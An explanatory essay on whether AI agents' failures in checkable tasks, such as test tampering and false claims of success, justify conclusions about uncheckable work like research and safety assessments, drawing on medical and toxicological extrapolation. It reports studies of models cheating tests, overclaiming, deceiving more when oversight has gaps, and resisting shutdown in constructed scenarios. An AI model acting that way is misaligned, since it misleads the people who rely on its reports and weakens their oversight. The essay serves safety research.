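# Can Failures in Checkable Tasks Serve as Evidence About Failures in Uncheckable Ones?

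## What makes a task checkable, and why does it matter?

AI developers learn much of what they know about their systems' errors from tasks whose answers they can check, such as writing programs that must pass a set of tests or solving mathematics problems with known solutions. People also want to use the same systems for tasks where nobody has an answer to compare with, such as judging which research is worth doing, advising on strategy, or assessing whether a new AI system is safe to release. Errors in these tasks may go unnoticed, so researchers observe a failure in a task they can check (the source task) and draw a conclusion about one they cannot (the target task). Whether that inference is sound depends on what caused the failure and on what the two tasks have in common.

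Suppose a software company gives a bug to a coding agent, an AI system that can read files, write code and run programs on its own. The agent changes some code and reports that all the tests now pass, but a colleague runs them and finds within seconds that three fail. Now suppose a laboratory asks a research agent whether a new training method makes AI models more honest. The agent runs forty experiments and reports that the evidence supports the method, but the experiments show only that the models admit mistakes more often when a question resembles the ones they saw in training. No command would expose this error. A careful reader might notice it, a later study might contradict the conclusion, or the laboratory might adopt the method and never learn that the evidence didn't support it. Both agents overclaim, meaning they report work as more complete, correct or successful than it is.

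A task is checkable if someone can test its result against a trusted standard, with reasonable effort, when the result arrives. It is uncheckable if no trusted standard is available when someone has to judge the result. Most tasks fall somewhere in between. For example, a set of tests may cover only half of what a program should do. Similarly, it is reasonable for an engineer to spend an hour checking a bridge design, but not an hour checking each of ten thousand chat replies.

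An uncheckable task can still have a right answer. The research agent's conclusion is true or false even if nobody can find out which. "Ground truth" usually means this correct answer, or the true quality of a piece of work. When ground truth is unavailable, a judge scores the work instead. The judge may be a person or another AI model, and either can be wrong.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) uses a related distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks, which the alignment researcher Jan Leike drew in 2024. (Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend.) A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. For a fuzzy task, a good answer is harder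 to specify, and reasonable experts may disagree.

A fuzzy task can still be checkable. Deciding whether a photograph contains a bus is fuzzy on this definition, because nobody can write down exactly which arrangements of colour and shape count as a bus, yet anyone can look and tell. Bowkis and colleagues likewise treat ordinary writing as fuzzy work that people can judge reliably. A crisp task can also be impossible to check when it is done. For example, nobody today can check a forecast that copper will cost more than a stated price on 1 January 2030.

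Bowkis and colleagues worry about a narrower class, hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is "systematically flawed". A laboratory could reduce random errors by asking ten reviewers and taking the majority view, but if reviewers all lean the same way, ten of them will return the same wrong answer with more confidence. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that light supposedly travelled through. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it without supporting evidence, and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905.

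### Why a check may be missing

Some tasks can't be checked yet but can be later. The copper forecast can be checked in 2030, and many research questions can be checked once somebody runs the decisive experiment. Bowkis and colleagues suggest making use of this delay by giving an agent a research problem that people solved after the agent's training data ends, then checking its answer against the published result.

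Waiting can be dangerous, however. Releasing a powerful AI system would eventually show whether it would do serious harm if it had the chance, but finding out this way would be an unacceptable risk. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, calls tasks that cannot be checked safely "unsafe to verify". He suggests that the lack of safe feedback may be part of what makes a task fuzzy, and a reason why AI systems could take over the work of making AI more capable sooner than the work of making it safe.

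Other work is checkable, but not by the person who has to accept it. A minister with no training in statistics can't check a model of an epidemic, though a statistician could find a mistake in it in an afternoon. Such tasks are useful in experiments because researchers can withhold the expert's verdict and later use it to score how well the non-expert did.

Experts disagree about the quality of some work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured this disagreement using proposals for AI safety research. For each research question, four experienced researchers scored a set of model-written proposals from one to five, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The experimenters measured how often one researcher's preference between two proposals was shared by researchers in the other pair. Before discussion, agreement was 53%, compared with 50% expected by chance.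 After discussion, it rose to 68% when counting only preferences that researchers held with strong confidence. It reached 77% on a final set of 92 comparisons, which included only proposals whose scores were at least two points apart. Some disagreements had mundane causes, such as a researcher misreading a proposal, but others were real differences of opinion about whether a technique would work.

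The best AI model that Baig and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the comparisons, give or take about ten percentage points. It is unclear what this figure measures. Human judgement serves as ground truth for want of anything better, so a model that noticed a flaw every researcher had missed would lose a point. The filtering also removed most of the disputed comparisons, where a bad judgement would be hardest to recognise.

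Finally, some work cannot be checked by anyone now, and waiting to check it later is unsafe. Bowkis and colleagues expect that arguments for the safety of an AI system far more capable than people may rest on concepts that no human can follow. There is no expert to consult, and the argument is meant to establish safety without waiting to see what the system does. Experiments can use delayed answers, withheld expert verdicts or expert agreement as stand-ins for this kind of work, but each provides a standard for judging answers that the real case lacks.

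### Judgement inside checkable work

Few tasks are fully checkable. The coding agent's tests pass or fail, but somebody had to decide which tests to write, and the agent had to decide whether to mention an odd warning. An agent that runs an experiment chooses what to plot and which patterns to flag. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of automated red teaming, in which an agent tries to provoke another model into bad behaviour. This takes judgement, even though it seems easy to check whether the model misbehaved. The agent must choose which behaviours to look for, construct a situation that might bring them out, interpret what the model did and decide how to present it. Those choices then affect larger judgements, such as whether the experiment was valid.

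A model that does well on the testable part of its work may still do poorly on the rest. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release. Mythos 5 solved some that no publicly available model had solved in METR's earlier tests. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first. A pass-or-fail test leaves out such choices, though one task is only weak evidence of a general pattern.

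### Failures and their mechanisms

The coding agent's false report is a failure, meaning a single event with a particular surface form. The failure mechanism is whatever produced that event, and several mechanisms are possible. The agent may have run the wrong folder of tests and seen them pass. It may have lost track of three failing tests in a long printout. Or it may have noticed the failing tests and reported success anyway, because its training had rewarded reports of success.

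The three failed tests could be substantial evidence about the research agent or hardly any, depending on what caused the false report. A mix-up over folders has no obvious counterpart when an agent weighs forty experiments, but a habit of reporting success whatever the result could well appear there too, and no test would expose it.

Training is a suspected cause because developers build these agents with reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more common. The grader may be a set of tests, a person or another model. Reward hacking is getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for instance by rewriting a test so that it always passes.

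Developers can measure cheating and false claims of success when they know the right answer in advance. Bowkis and colleagues cite two results from impossible coding tasks, which the models' developers published in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. Impossibility is the trusted standard in these tests because any claim to have completed an impossible task is false. The percentages do not apply to ordinary coding, where an honest solution usually exists, and neither shows what caused the behaviour.

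### Errors that nobody detects

One proposal for making future AI systems safe is to let AI agents do a growing share of the alignment research. Each round would end in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next system is not scheming (strategically pursuing a hidden objective). Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could go badly wrong even if the agents have no hidden objective and nobody sabotages the research. The research could look convincing but contain systematic errors that no one detects, and the developers would then release a dangerous system believing it was safe.

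They start from the fact that nobody can safely put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens. Researchers must instead use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply about the real system. That judgement is a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task. If people train agents on flawed human verdicts, the agents will tend to make the mistakes that people fail to notice. Later work exposes such mistakes in most sciences, but here the first sign of an error could be the catastrophe that the assessment was supposed to rule out.

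Agents may also make mistakes that human reviewers would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Combining many studies is also risky because studies that share a hidden assumption can all be wrong for the same reason.

This is an argument rather than a measured result. It draws on errors that people have caught in current models, such as false proofs and cheated tests, and Bowkis and colleagues grant that many of these are still relatively easy to catch. Their forecast about uncheckable work is therefore partly an extrapolation from checkable work. They acknowledge that if nobody can score performance on the real task, nobody can directly measure whether performance on a substitute carries over to it.

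### Decisions that rest on the inference

Companies already rely on inferences of this kind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues in part that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. No single test could settle that. Anthropic draws on its experience with earlier models and with adversarially designed training processes, an analysis of how the current models were trained, and an assessment of their alignment. Much of this support depends on applying findings from one set of models or circumstances to another. Anthropic notes that this could fail if models recognise tests more often than the company believes, or if their capabilities and propensities change suddenly with scale.

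Three METR researchers reviewed the argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if one existed. Their review was relatively light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

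The agreement thus relies on the part of the question that is closer to checkable. Evaluators can test what a model is able to do by giving it hard tasks, but they have to infer what it would do in a situation too dangerous to create. Even the evidence on capabilities is incomplete, because METR could not establish an upper limit on the abilities of Mythos 5, one of the models that the risk report covers, with the tasks it had. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which followed in November. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. It considered it plausible, but did not conclude, that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

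## How much should a failure in one kind of task change beliefs about another?

Suppose a laboratory catches its coding agent rewriting a test that the agent's program could not pass. The laboratory also uses the agent to write up research that nobody can check, and it wants to know whether those reports are likely to overstate their findings. That depends on what caused the tampering, and the tampering alone may reveal little about its cause.

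An agent that edits tests may have a general disposition to make its work look successful, whatever the task. Or it may have only a local habit of editing tests, which training rewarded and which would not affect tasks without tests. Ryan Greenblatt argues for something close to a general disposition in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), which draws on his work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He calls it "apparent-success-seeking" and suspects that it operates across many subjects, though he thinks it is mixed with narrower habits that training rewarded.

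### Weighing the two explanations

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the observation if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the first explanation against the second after the observation equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio.

The numbers in this example are invented. The laboratory initially assigns a probability of 0.30 to the general disposition and 0.70 to the local habit, so the odds of a general disposition are about 0.43. It estimates that an agent would tamper with a test during a week's work with probability 0.6 if it had the general disposition and 0.5 if it had the local habit. Seeing tampering therefore multiplies the odds by 1.2, to 0.51, which raises the probability of a general disposition only to 0.34. The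 increase is small because tampering is almost as likely under the local habit as under the general disposition.

Now suppose the laboratory finds that the agent overclaimed in a task that had no tests, for example by describing a half-finished literature review as complete. The likelihood is again 0.6 under the general disposition, but only 0.1 under the local habit. This observation alone would raise the probability of a general disposition from 0.30 to 0.72. Together, the two observations raise it to 0.76.

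| Observation | Likelihood under a general disposition | Likelihood under a local habit | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a general disposition, starting from 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test tampering | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.34 |
| Overclaiming where no test existed | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 0.72 |
| Both | 0.36 | 0.05 | 7.2 | 0.76 |

The last row multiplies the two ratios. That is legitimate only if, under each explanation, one failure makes the other no more likely.

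How much a failure should change beliefs about another task depends on the likelihood ratio, not on the failure's severity. Deleting a whole test suite is more alarming than editing one line, but if the probability of deletion is 0.06 for models that also fail at uncheckable tasks and 0.05 for models that don't, the ratio is only 1.2.

Real cases have more than two possible explanations. One is an honest mistake, which can happen whether or not a task has tests. Greenblatt says that for many of his examples it is unclear how much of the problem comes from the model's aims and how much from its abilities. In one case, a script for setting up new machines printed errors, and the agent reported only that the task was done. When he asked about it later, the agent's answer showed that it had noticed the failure. This makes an honest mistake less likely and the case better evidence of a tendency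 to overclaim.

How researchers found the failure also matters. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) set out to measure "unsanctioned behaviour", roughly actions by a model that people would disapprove of. The first versions of the tests typically produced none, so the researchers altered them until some appeared. They consider this acceptable for showing that safeguards can fail, but warn that it undermines conclusions about why those safeguards fail.

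Suppose, using the invented numbers, that researchers try thirty unrelated set-ups without tests and announce only that at least one produced overclaiming. An agent with the general disposition would almost certainly overclaim at least once, and an agent with the local habit would do so with probability 0.96, so the likelihood ratio falls from 6 to 1.04. The announcement would be far more informative if it included how many of the thirty set-ups produced the failure.

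Järviniemi and colleagues prefer to change one feature of a situation at a time. If a model resists being shut down in a specially written scenario, it may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or that particular scenario may just have induced it to resist. Removing the threat to the model while keeping everything else the same helps distinguish these explanations. When they altered their tests to produce more unsanctioned behaviour, they tried the changes on random combinations of features, so that their choice of changes would not favour the combinations they expected to produce it.

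### Choosing a starting probability

The starting figure of 0.30 is arbitrary, and the evidence on whether failures tend to go together in current models is mixed. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) scored 24 models on 37 behaviours, such as admitting uncertainty and accepting correction, across 904 scenarios. A model that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on most of the others. A single statistical factor accounted for 60% of the variation, and the next largest for 8%.

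Other tests suggest that failures are more specific to the kind of task. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how often models use harmful tools when under pressure, found that safety weaknesses differed greatly between domains. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 1,532 tasks in two versions, one neutral and one with an added inducement to deceive, such as a reward or a gap in oversight. With an inducement, DeepSeek V4-Pro deceived in 81% of tasks that involved using tools and reporting the results, but in only 22% of coding tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 deceived less often in the tool tasks (36%) than in the coding tasks (68%).

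Petrova and Burden's factor describes differences between models, so it doesn't show that two failures in the same model share a cause. General capability also explains about half of the variation in the models' scores on the factor. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that developers may have applied similar training to many behaviours at once, and that 24 models are too few to be sure the factor is stable. A laboratory could reasonably choose a starting probability well above or below 0.30. The same case of overclaiming would raise it from 0.10 to 0.40, or from 0.50 to 0.86.

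### Four conclusions of rising strength

Even a laboratory convinced of a general disposition could draw several conclusions about uncheckable work, each usually requiring more evidence than the last. The weakest is that the failure can occur in such work. One well-documented case may be enough to support this, provided that the uncheckable task has the conditions under which the mechanism operates. For overclaiming, any task that ends in a report has them.

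A stronger conclusion is that the failure does occur in the target task under ordinary use. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar distinction when comparing two 2024 experiments on scheming. Meinke and colleagues gave models a goal, often telling them that nothing else mattered, and tested whether the models could scheme to achieve it. Greenblatt and colleagues relied mainly on motivations the model already had, so Carlsmith regards their results as more direct evidence of a propensity to scheme.

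A third conclusion is that the failure occurs at a given rate in the target. Drawing this conclusion requires knowing how the target's tasks and conditions compare with the source's. Greenblatt saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time on some sets of very hard tasks that had no clean automatic score, but he was unsure how broadly that rate applied.

The conclusion that needs the most evidence is that a given remedy will work in the target task. Making test files read-only stops an agent from editing them but doesn't help with a research report. Remedies that apply to more kinds of task can also fail when conditions change. Greenblatt found that a checklist to complete before stopping helped Opus 4.5 finish its work, but a very thorough version seemed to make Opus 4.6 perform worse overall. Similarly, in medicine, Cartwright (2011) argued in *A philosopher's view of the long road from RCTs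 to effectiveness* that randomised controlled trials justify predictions about what will happen in practice only under a series of strong assumptions.

One possible remedy for poor performance on uncheckable work is to train the model on a related task that is easier to check, known as a training proxy. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will become better at designing experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. They identify three conditions for this to succeed:

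- Performance on the proxy reliably indicates performance on the true task.
- This link holds when the model moves from training to actual use.
- The model's performance itself holds up under the same move.

They are less worried about the move to actual use, partly because developers can keep training a model on data from that use. It is harder to establish a link between predicting the results of existing honesty tests and finding out whether a model is honest. If the tests are flawed, a model could become excellent at the first task and still be poor at the second.

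### What a clean record shows

Laboratories also draw conclusions from an absence of failures. Suppose people check 300 of an agent's reports and find nothing false. If 1% of the agent's reports were false, this would happen only about 5% of the time, so the true rate is probably below 1%. But this holds only for reports like the ones checked.

The agent's clean record on checked reports is evidence against the idea that it overclaims everywhere. The record is much weaker evidence that the agent is honest everywhere rather than only where a check is likely, because either kind of agent would probably produce it. If the probability of a clean record is 0.95 for the first kind and 0.90 for the second, the likelihood ratio is 1.06, and a probability of 0.50 that the agent is honest everywhere rises to 0.51. Checking thousands more reports of the same kind would hardly help, because both kinds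 of agent would probably pass those checks too.

Training against a grader that misses some falsehoods could cause this even if the agent isn't planning to deceive anyone.

Xu and colleagues found that good behaviour under one set of conditions can be a poor guide to behaviour under another. In long-running tasks, which require an agent to keep its records accurate as new facts arrive, Grok 4.5 deceived in 3% of cases under neutral instructions and in more than 99% when it had an inducement.

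### Carrying a rate from one set of tasks to another

Sometimes researchers can carry a rate over if they adjust it. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out conditions under which this is legitimate. In their example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to apply the results to New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment affects older people differently, the average result from Los Angeles will be wrong for New York. But if people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the researchers can take the result for each age group and weight it by that group's share of New York's population:

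P∗(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | do(x), z) P∗(z)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- P is a probability in the source population (Los Angeles), and P∗ is a probability in the target population (New York).
- y is the outcome, and x is the treatment.
- do(x) means that the experimenters assign the treatment, as opposed to observing people who chose it.
- z is the feature that differs between the populations, here the age group.
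- The vertical bar means "given", and Σz means "add up over all values of z".

The left side is therefore the probability of the outcome in New York if everyone there received the treatment. On the right, P(y | do(x), z) is the probability of the outcome in one age group of the Los Angeles trial, and P∗(z) is the proportion of New Yorkers in that group.

For an AI agent, the source could be a set of checkable tasks and the target a set of uncheckable ones. Then x is giving the agent a task with certain instructions, y is a false report of success, and z is whether the task is easy or hard. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agent makes false reports on 2% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. If a fifth of the tasks are hard, the expected rate of false reports is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%. If four fifths are hard, it is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 20% = 16.4%. A laboratory that measured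 5.6% on mostly easy coding tasks and applied it to mostly hard research tasks would underestimate the rate by a factor of almost three, even though the agent behaved identically on tasks of equal difficulty.

This adjustment requires knowing how many of the target tasks are hard. Researchers can judge the difficulty of a coding task by how often people or agents fail it, but nobody can count failures on an uncheckable task. They might use the length of the instructions as a substitute. Pearl and Bareinboim show why substitutes are risky with an example in which language skill stands in for age. If New Yorkers reach a given level of skill at a different age from people in Los Angeles, then people with equal skill in the two cities will differ in age and may respond differently to the same treatment. Long instructions may likewise mean that a coding problem is hard but only that a strategy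 task has a lot of background material, in which case weighting by length would give the wrong failure rate.

### When checking changes the rate

The formula also assumes that, among tasks with the same treatment and the same z, no other difference between source and target affects the outcome. Checkability itself is the obvious difference that could violate this assumption. Suppose the agent is more careless or more misleading where no test can catch it, and makes false reports on 10% of easy uncheckable tasks and 40% of hard ones. If four fifths of the tasks are hard, the true rate is 34%, about twice the 16.4% that the formula predicts. Reweighting can't correct this error, because the 2% and 20% rates from easy and hard checkable tasks don't apply to uncheckable ones.

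Some evidence suggests that checking affects how often models deceive. In *DecepEval*, models given an inducement to deceive did so in an average of 37% of coding tasks, 51% of tool-use tasks and 87% of long-running tasks. Xu and colleagues suggest that the explicit checks available in coding may explain its lower rate. However, the three kinds of task also differ in length, subject and many other ways. The gap between coding and tool use nearly disappeared under neutral instructions, with both rates averaging just under 10%.

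A cleaner comparison keeps the task the same and changes the oversight. One inducement in *DecepEval* was an opportunity to deceive, such as a system that checks only whether all the attachments are present and relies on the agent for the rest. In tool-use tasks, this raised the deception rate of all nine models. Part of the effect could come from the added text drawing a model's attention to the gap in oversight, rather than from the gap itself.

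Järviniemi and colleagues report results that suggest a smaller effect. They tested 23 models in 11 simulated settings and varied 12 features of those settings. One feature was whether the scenario implied that people would review the model's actions, and it was not among the four with the largest effects on unsanctioned behaviour. But a hint that someone may look is weaker than a test that is certain to run, so a model could respond to the two differently.

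Deception rates also differ within software work. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) compared seven models across six stages of software development and found the most deception in system design, where it classed about 65% of responses as active deception. Design work is open-ended, so it is harder to determine whether a proposal can meet every requirement. Some of the difference may therefore come from the difficulty of knowing the answer rather than a greater willingness to mislead.

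If checkability affects the outcome directly, even separate failure rates for easy and hard checkable tasks cannot establish the rate in uncheckable ones. In the simplest case that Pearl and Bareinboim analyse, researchers must measure outcomes in the target population itself. That may be possible for a medical treatment, but nobody can tell which reports on an uncheckable task were false. Philosophers of science call a related problem the extrapolator's circle, in which justifying an inference seems to require already knowing its conclusion.

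The laboratory could still treat the 16.4% as at least a minimum for tasks without checks if it were sure that removing checks never makes an agent more truthful. This is plausible but not certain, since a test also gives an agent something to cheat. Claude Sonnet 5 deceived more often in coding than in tool use, which is a reason for caution.

### Evidence that repeats itself

Several studies are better than one only to the extent that they provide separate evidence. Suppose five studies each favour the general disposition with a likelihood ratio of 2. If they are independent, together they multiply the odds by 2⁵, or 32, and raise the probability from 0.30 to 0.93. If they all repeat one finding, for instance because they analyse the same transcripts, they only double the odds and raise the probability to 0.46.

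Most sets of studies fall in between. Suppose a single AI judge scored all five studies, and there is a one-in-ten chance that it has a fault that made every result positive regardless of the truth. If the judge is sound, each study has a 0.8 chance of a positive result under the general disposition and a 0.4 chance under the local habit. Allowing for the possible fault, the chance of five positive results is 0.39 under the general disposition and 0.11 under the local habit. The combined ratio falls from 32 to 3.6, and the final probability from 0.93 to 0.61.

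Studies by Xu and colleagues, Petrova and Burden, and Järviniemi and colleagues share a method: all used language models to judge other models' behaviour. Human checks provide some reassurance. In *DecepEval*, the judge matched the combined verdict of human reviewers on 97 of 100 cases. But people and models may miss the same things. The human raters and the AI judge in Petrova and Burden's study also often cited different reasons for their scores, even though the scores were usually similar.

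The same problem affects the safety assessments that worry Bowkis and colleagues, even if no individual study contains an error. They imagine ten papers, each providing some evidence that a new AI agent is not scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how agents behave, the risk is much higher than if the papers were independent. Research agents may share training data and biases, human reviewers may share blind spots, and studies may share assumptions and methods.

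These connections can be hard to find. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can depend on one another even if no two of them are correlated. New abilities can also undermine many studies at once. For example, if an agent learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable.

An assessor could avoid some of this by relying on a few key papers, but would then have to trust whoever selected them, and that may be another AI agent. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using a Bayesian belief network, a technique from safety engineering that maps how pieces of evidence depend on one another. The network can represent only the connections that someone has thought to include.

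Varying the evidence is another way to reduce the problem. *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments* (Hartmann and Bovens, 2001) examines the idea that positive results from several independent instruments support a hypothesis more than positive results from one. This is plausible, though later philosophers have found exceptions. It suggests that a laboratory with five coding benchmarks, all scored by the same AI judge, should look for overclaiming in a different kind of work, and establish the truth in a different way, before adding a sixth coding benchmark.

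## How do other sciences reason about a target they cannot examine?

Even with varied experiments, researchers need a reason to apply the results to the uncheckable task. Other fields have debated such reasons for decades. Toxicologists cannot deliberately give people a suspected carcinogen, drug developers may be unable to wait years to count deaths, and physicists cannot take measurements beside a black hole. All of them study a substitute and then have to justify applying the results to the target.

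### From animals to people

A toxicologist who finds that a substance causes tumours in rats may want to infer that it also does so in people. *Causal Disanalogy I* (LaFollette and Shanks, 1996) sets three conditions for such an argument. Rats and people must share causes, not just outward similarities. Those causes must be connected with the tumours. The species must also have no other causal difference that would change the result.

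The hardest thing to establish is that there are no other differences, because evolution often gives species different ways of doing the same job. Pigs and people both convert phenol, a toxic chemical, into a form that is easier to excrete. People do about 80% of this by combining the phenol with sulphate, whereas pigs do about 95% by combining it with glucuronic acid. A substance that interfered with one of these reactions could affect the two species very differently.

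Experiments can also introduce differences between the animals and people. LaFollette and Shanks point out that rats may receive a toxin by a different route than people do. A treatment may also relieve the symptoms of a disease that researchers induced in animals but fail in people, whose disease has a different cause.

Researchers can't tell whether such differences exist without testing people, and if they could test people, they would not need the rats. The philosopher Daniel Steel named this problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). One way to avoid it is to assume that animals and people are alike unless researchers have a specific reason to think otherwise. But Trott observes in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, that this rule permits the most extrapolation when researchers know the least about either species, because they will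 then know of few differences.

Steel answers that partial knowledge of the target can be enough. In his method, comparative process tracing, researchers first work out stage by stage how the cause produces the effect in the animal. They then compare the animal with people only at the stages where a difference is likely and would matter.

His main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison produced by mould. It caused liver cancer in rats but apparently not in mice, so researchers needed to know which animal was the better guide. People with more exposure to aflatoxin had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes the same disease. The comparison went roughly as follows:

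- The liver first converts the poison into another compound. This happens in mice, rats and people, and fastest in mice.
- A second set of reactions can make that compound harmless. These reactions are extremely effective in mice but not in rats or people.
- In rats, the compound binds to DNA and produces a characteristic mutation. Researchers found the mutation in cancer-promoting genes of exposed rats but not of unexposed ones.
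- Human cells in the laboratory developed the same kind of mutation.

Steel concluded that the rat was the better model. He also argued that researchers can often concentrate on what he called a bottleneck, a late stage through which every influence on the outcome must pass. If all routes from aflatoxin to cancer go through DNA damage, and the damage is similar in rats and people, then any earlier differences between them did not make the damage different.

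Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, deny that this escapes the circle. Each comparison required a study of people or human tissue, and they argue that these studies made the rat experiments redundant. That seems too strong, because cells and blood samples cannot develop liver cancer, so researchers still needed the rats to show that the DNA damage leads to tumours. But the inference then depends on this last stage working in people as it does in rats, which researchers could not establish from the human samples.

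Howick and colleagues' doubts about bottlenecks are harder to answer. A substance may produce the outcome by a route nobody has thought of, in which case similarity at the supposed bottleneck proves little. They accept that knowing the mechanism can provide a warning. The drug benoxaprofen worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65 but killed some elderly patients after it entered general use. The liver breaks the drug down, and frail elderly people have weaker liver function, so doctors could have suspected the danger. Justifying an extrapolation is harder than blocking it, because it requires ruling out every difference that matters, while one known difference may be enough to block it.

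*Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) identifies another limit, which is that predicting the effect of something that has not yet happened is harder than explaining something that has. In the aflatoxin case, people had already eaten the toxin and developed cancer, so the question was whether one had caused the other. Suppose instead that free bed nets have reduced malaria in one country, and officials want to know whether they would do so in another. The nets work only if people hang them properly, and in some places people have used them for fishing instead. Officials cannot observe how people will use the nets before they arrive, and handing some out to see would mean running the experiment in the target country.

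Reweighting the first country's results, as Pearl and Bareinboim did for age, would not help if people in the second country use the nets differently. Khosrowi suggests studying parts of the process separately, for instance by testing the insecticide on local mosquitoes and asking residents what they would do with a net. Their answers could be wrong or strategic, but they would give some information about the target without the full experiment.

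### Substitute measurements in medicine

Medical researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint, meaning something that they can observe sooner or more cheaply than the outcome they care about. A trial might record blood pressure rather than wait for heart attacks. It is tempting to accept any surrogate that correlates well with the outcome, but Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a much stricter standard. A test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. His main requirement for this is:

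λ(t | S(t), x) = λ(t | S(t))

The symbols have the following meanings:

- λ is the rate at which the true outcome, such as death, occurs at time t.
- S(t) is the history of the surrogate up to that time.
- x is the treatment that the patient receives.

Prentice required that, once doctors know how the surrogate has behaved, knowing which treatment a patient received does not help them predict death. The treatment can then affect survival only in ways the surrogate captures. Prentice also required the surrogate to help predict the outcome, and excluded cases in which a treatment changes the surrogate in ways whose effects on average risk cancel out.

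Whether a surrogate meets this standard depends on the treatments being compared. Blood pressure might be suitable for comparing drugs that lower it, but probably not drugs that lower cholesterol, which affect heart disease by another route. Defining the surrogate can be difficult too. Prentice considered using diagnoses of advanced breast cancer in place of deaths to evaluate screening programmes. The definition of "advanced" must be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out rarely kill. But if the definition is broadened to achieve this, screened and unscreened women may face different risks after such a diagnosis, and the surrogate would then fail the standard.

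The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial showed that a plausible surrogate can fail badly. Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats starting in the lower chambers are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppress these beats, and many doctors expected the drugs to save lives. The trial recruited survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour but few or no symptoms. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients entered an initial phase in which doctors looked among three drugs for one that suppressed each patient's extra beats. They found one for 1,727 patients, whom the researchers then randomly assigned to an active drug or a placebo. So a drug had already improved the surrogate for every patient in the main comparison.

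After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking the matching placebos. The researchers stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) reported a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5%).

The link between extra beats and death was real, but the drugs also affected survival in another way. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026) offers a likely explanation, which is that flecainide slows electrical signals in the heart. In muscle that is short of blood, this may let a signal circle back and start a dangerous rhythm. Measuring extra beats could not reveal that risk in advance.

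Howick and colleagues use the trial as an example of mechanistic reasoning that failed because it left out a mechanism. According to *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, the philosopher Bennett Holman instead sees it as a case of massive bias from commercial sponsorship, and denies that it shows statistical evidence to be better than mechanistic evidence. If he is right, part of the problem was who had produced and promoted the evidence for the drugs, though the surrogate was misleading about survival either way.

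Doctors also later extrapolated the trial's bad result too widely. Karakasis and colleagues accept the finding but argue that it came from a particular group of patients. Many had weakened hearts, and more than a third had received no treatment to reopen blocked arteries. Doctors nevertheless came to avoid flecainide in many other kinds of heart disease. In one later observational study, patients with obstructed coronary arteries did worse on drugs of this type than on an alternative, but selected patients with milder disease showed no increase in deaths. This evidence is only suggestive because doctors had chosen who received which drug, but a failure can be as specific to its circumstances as a success.

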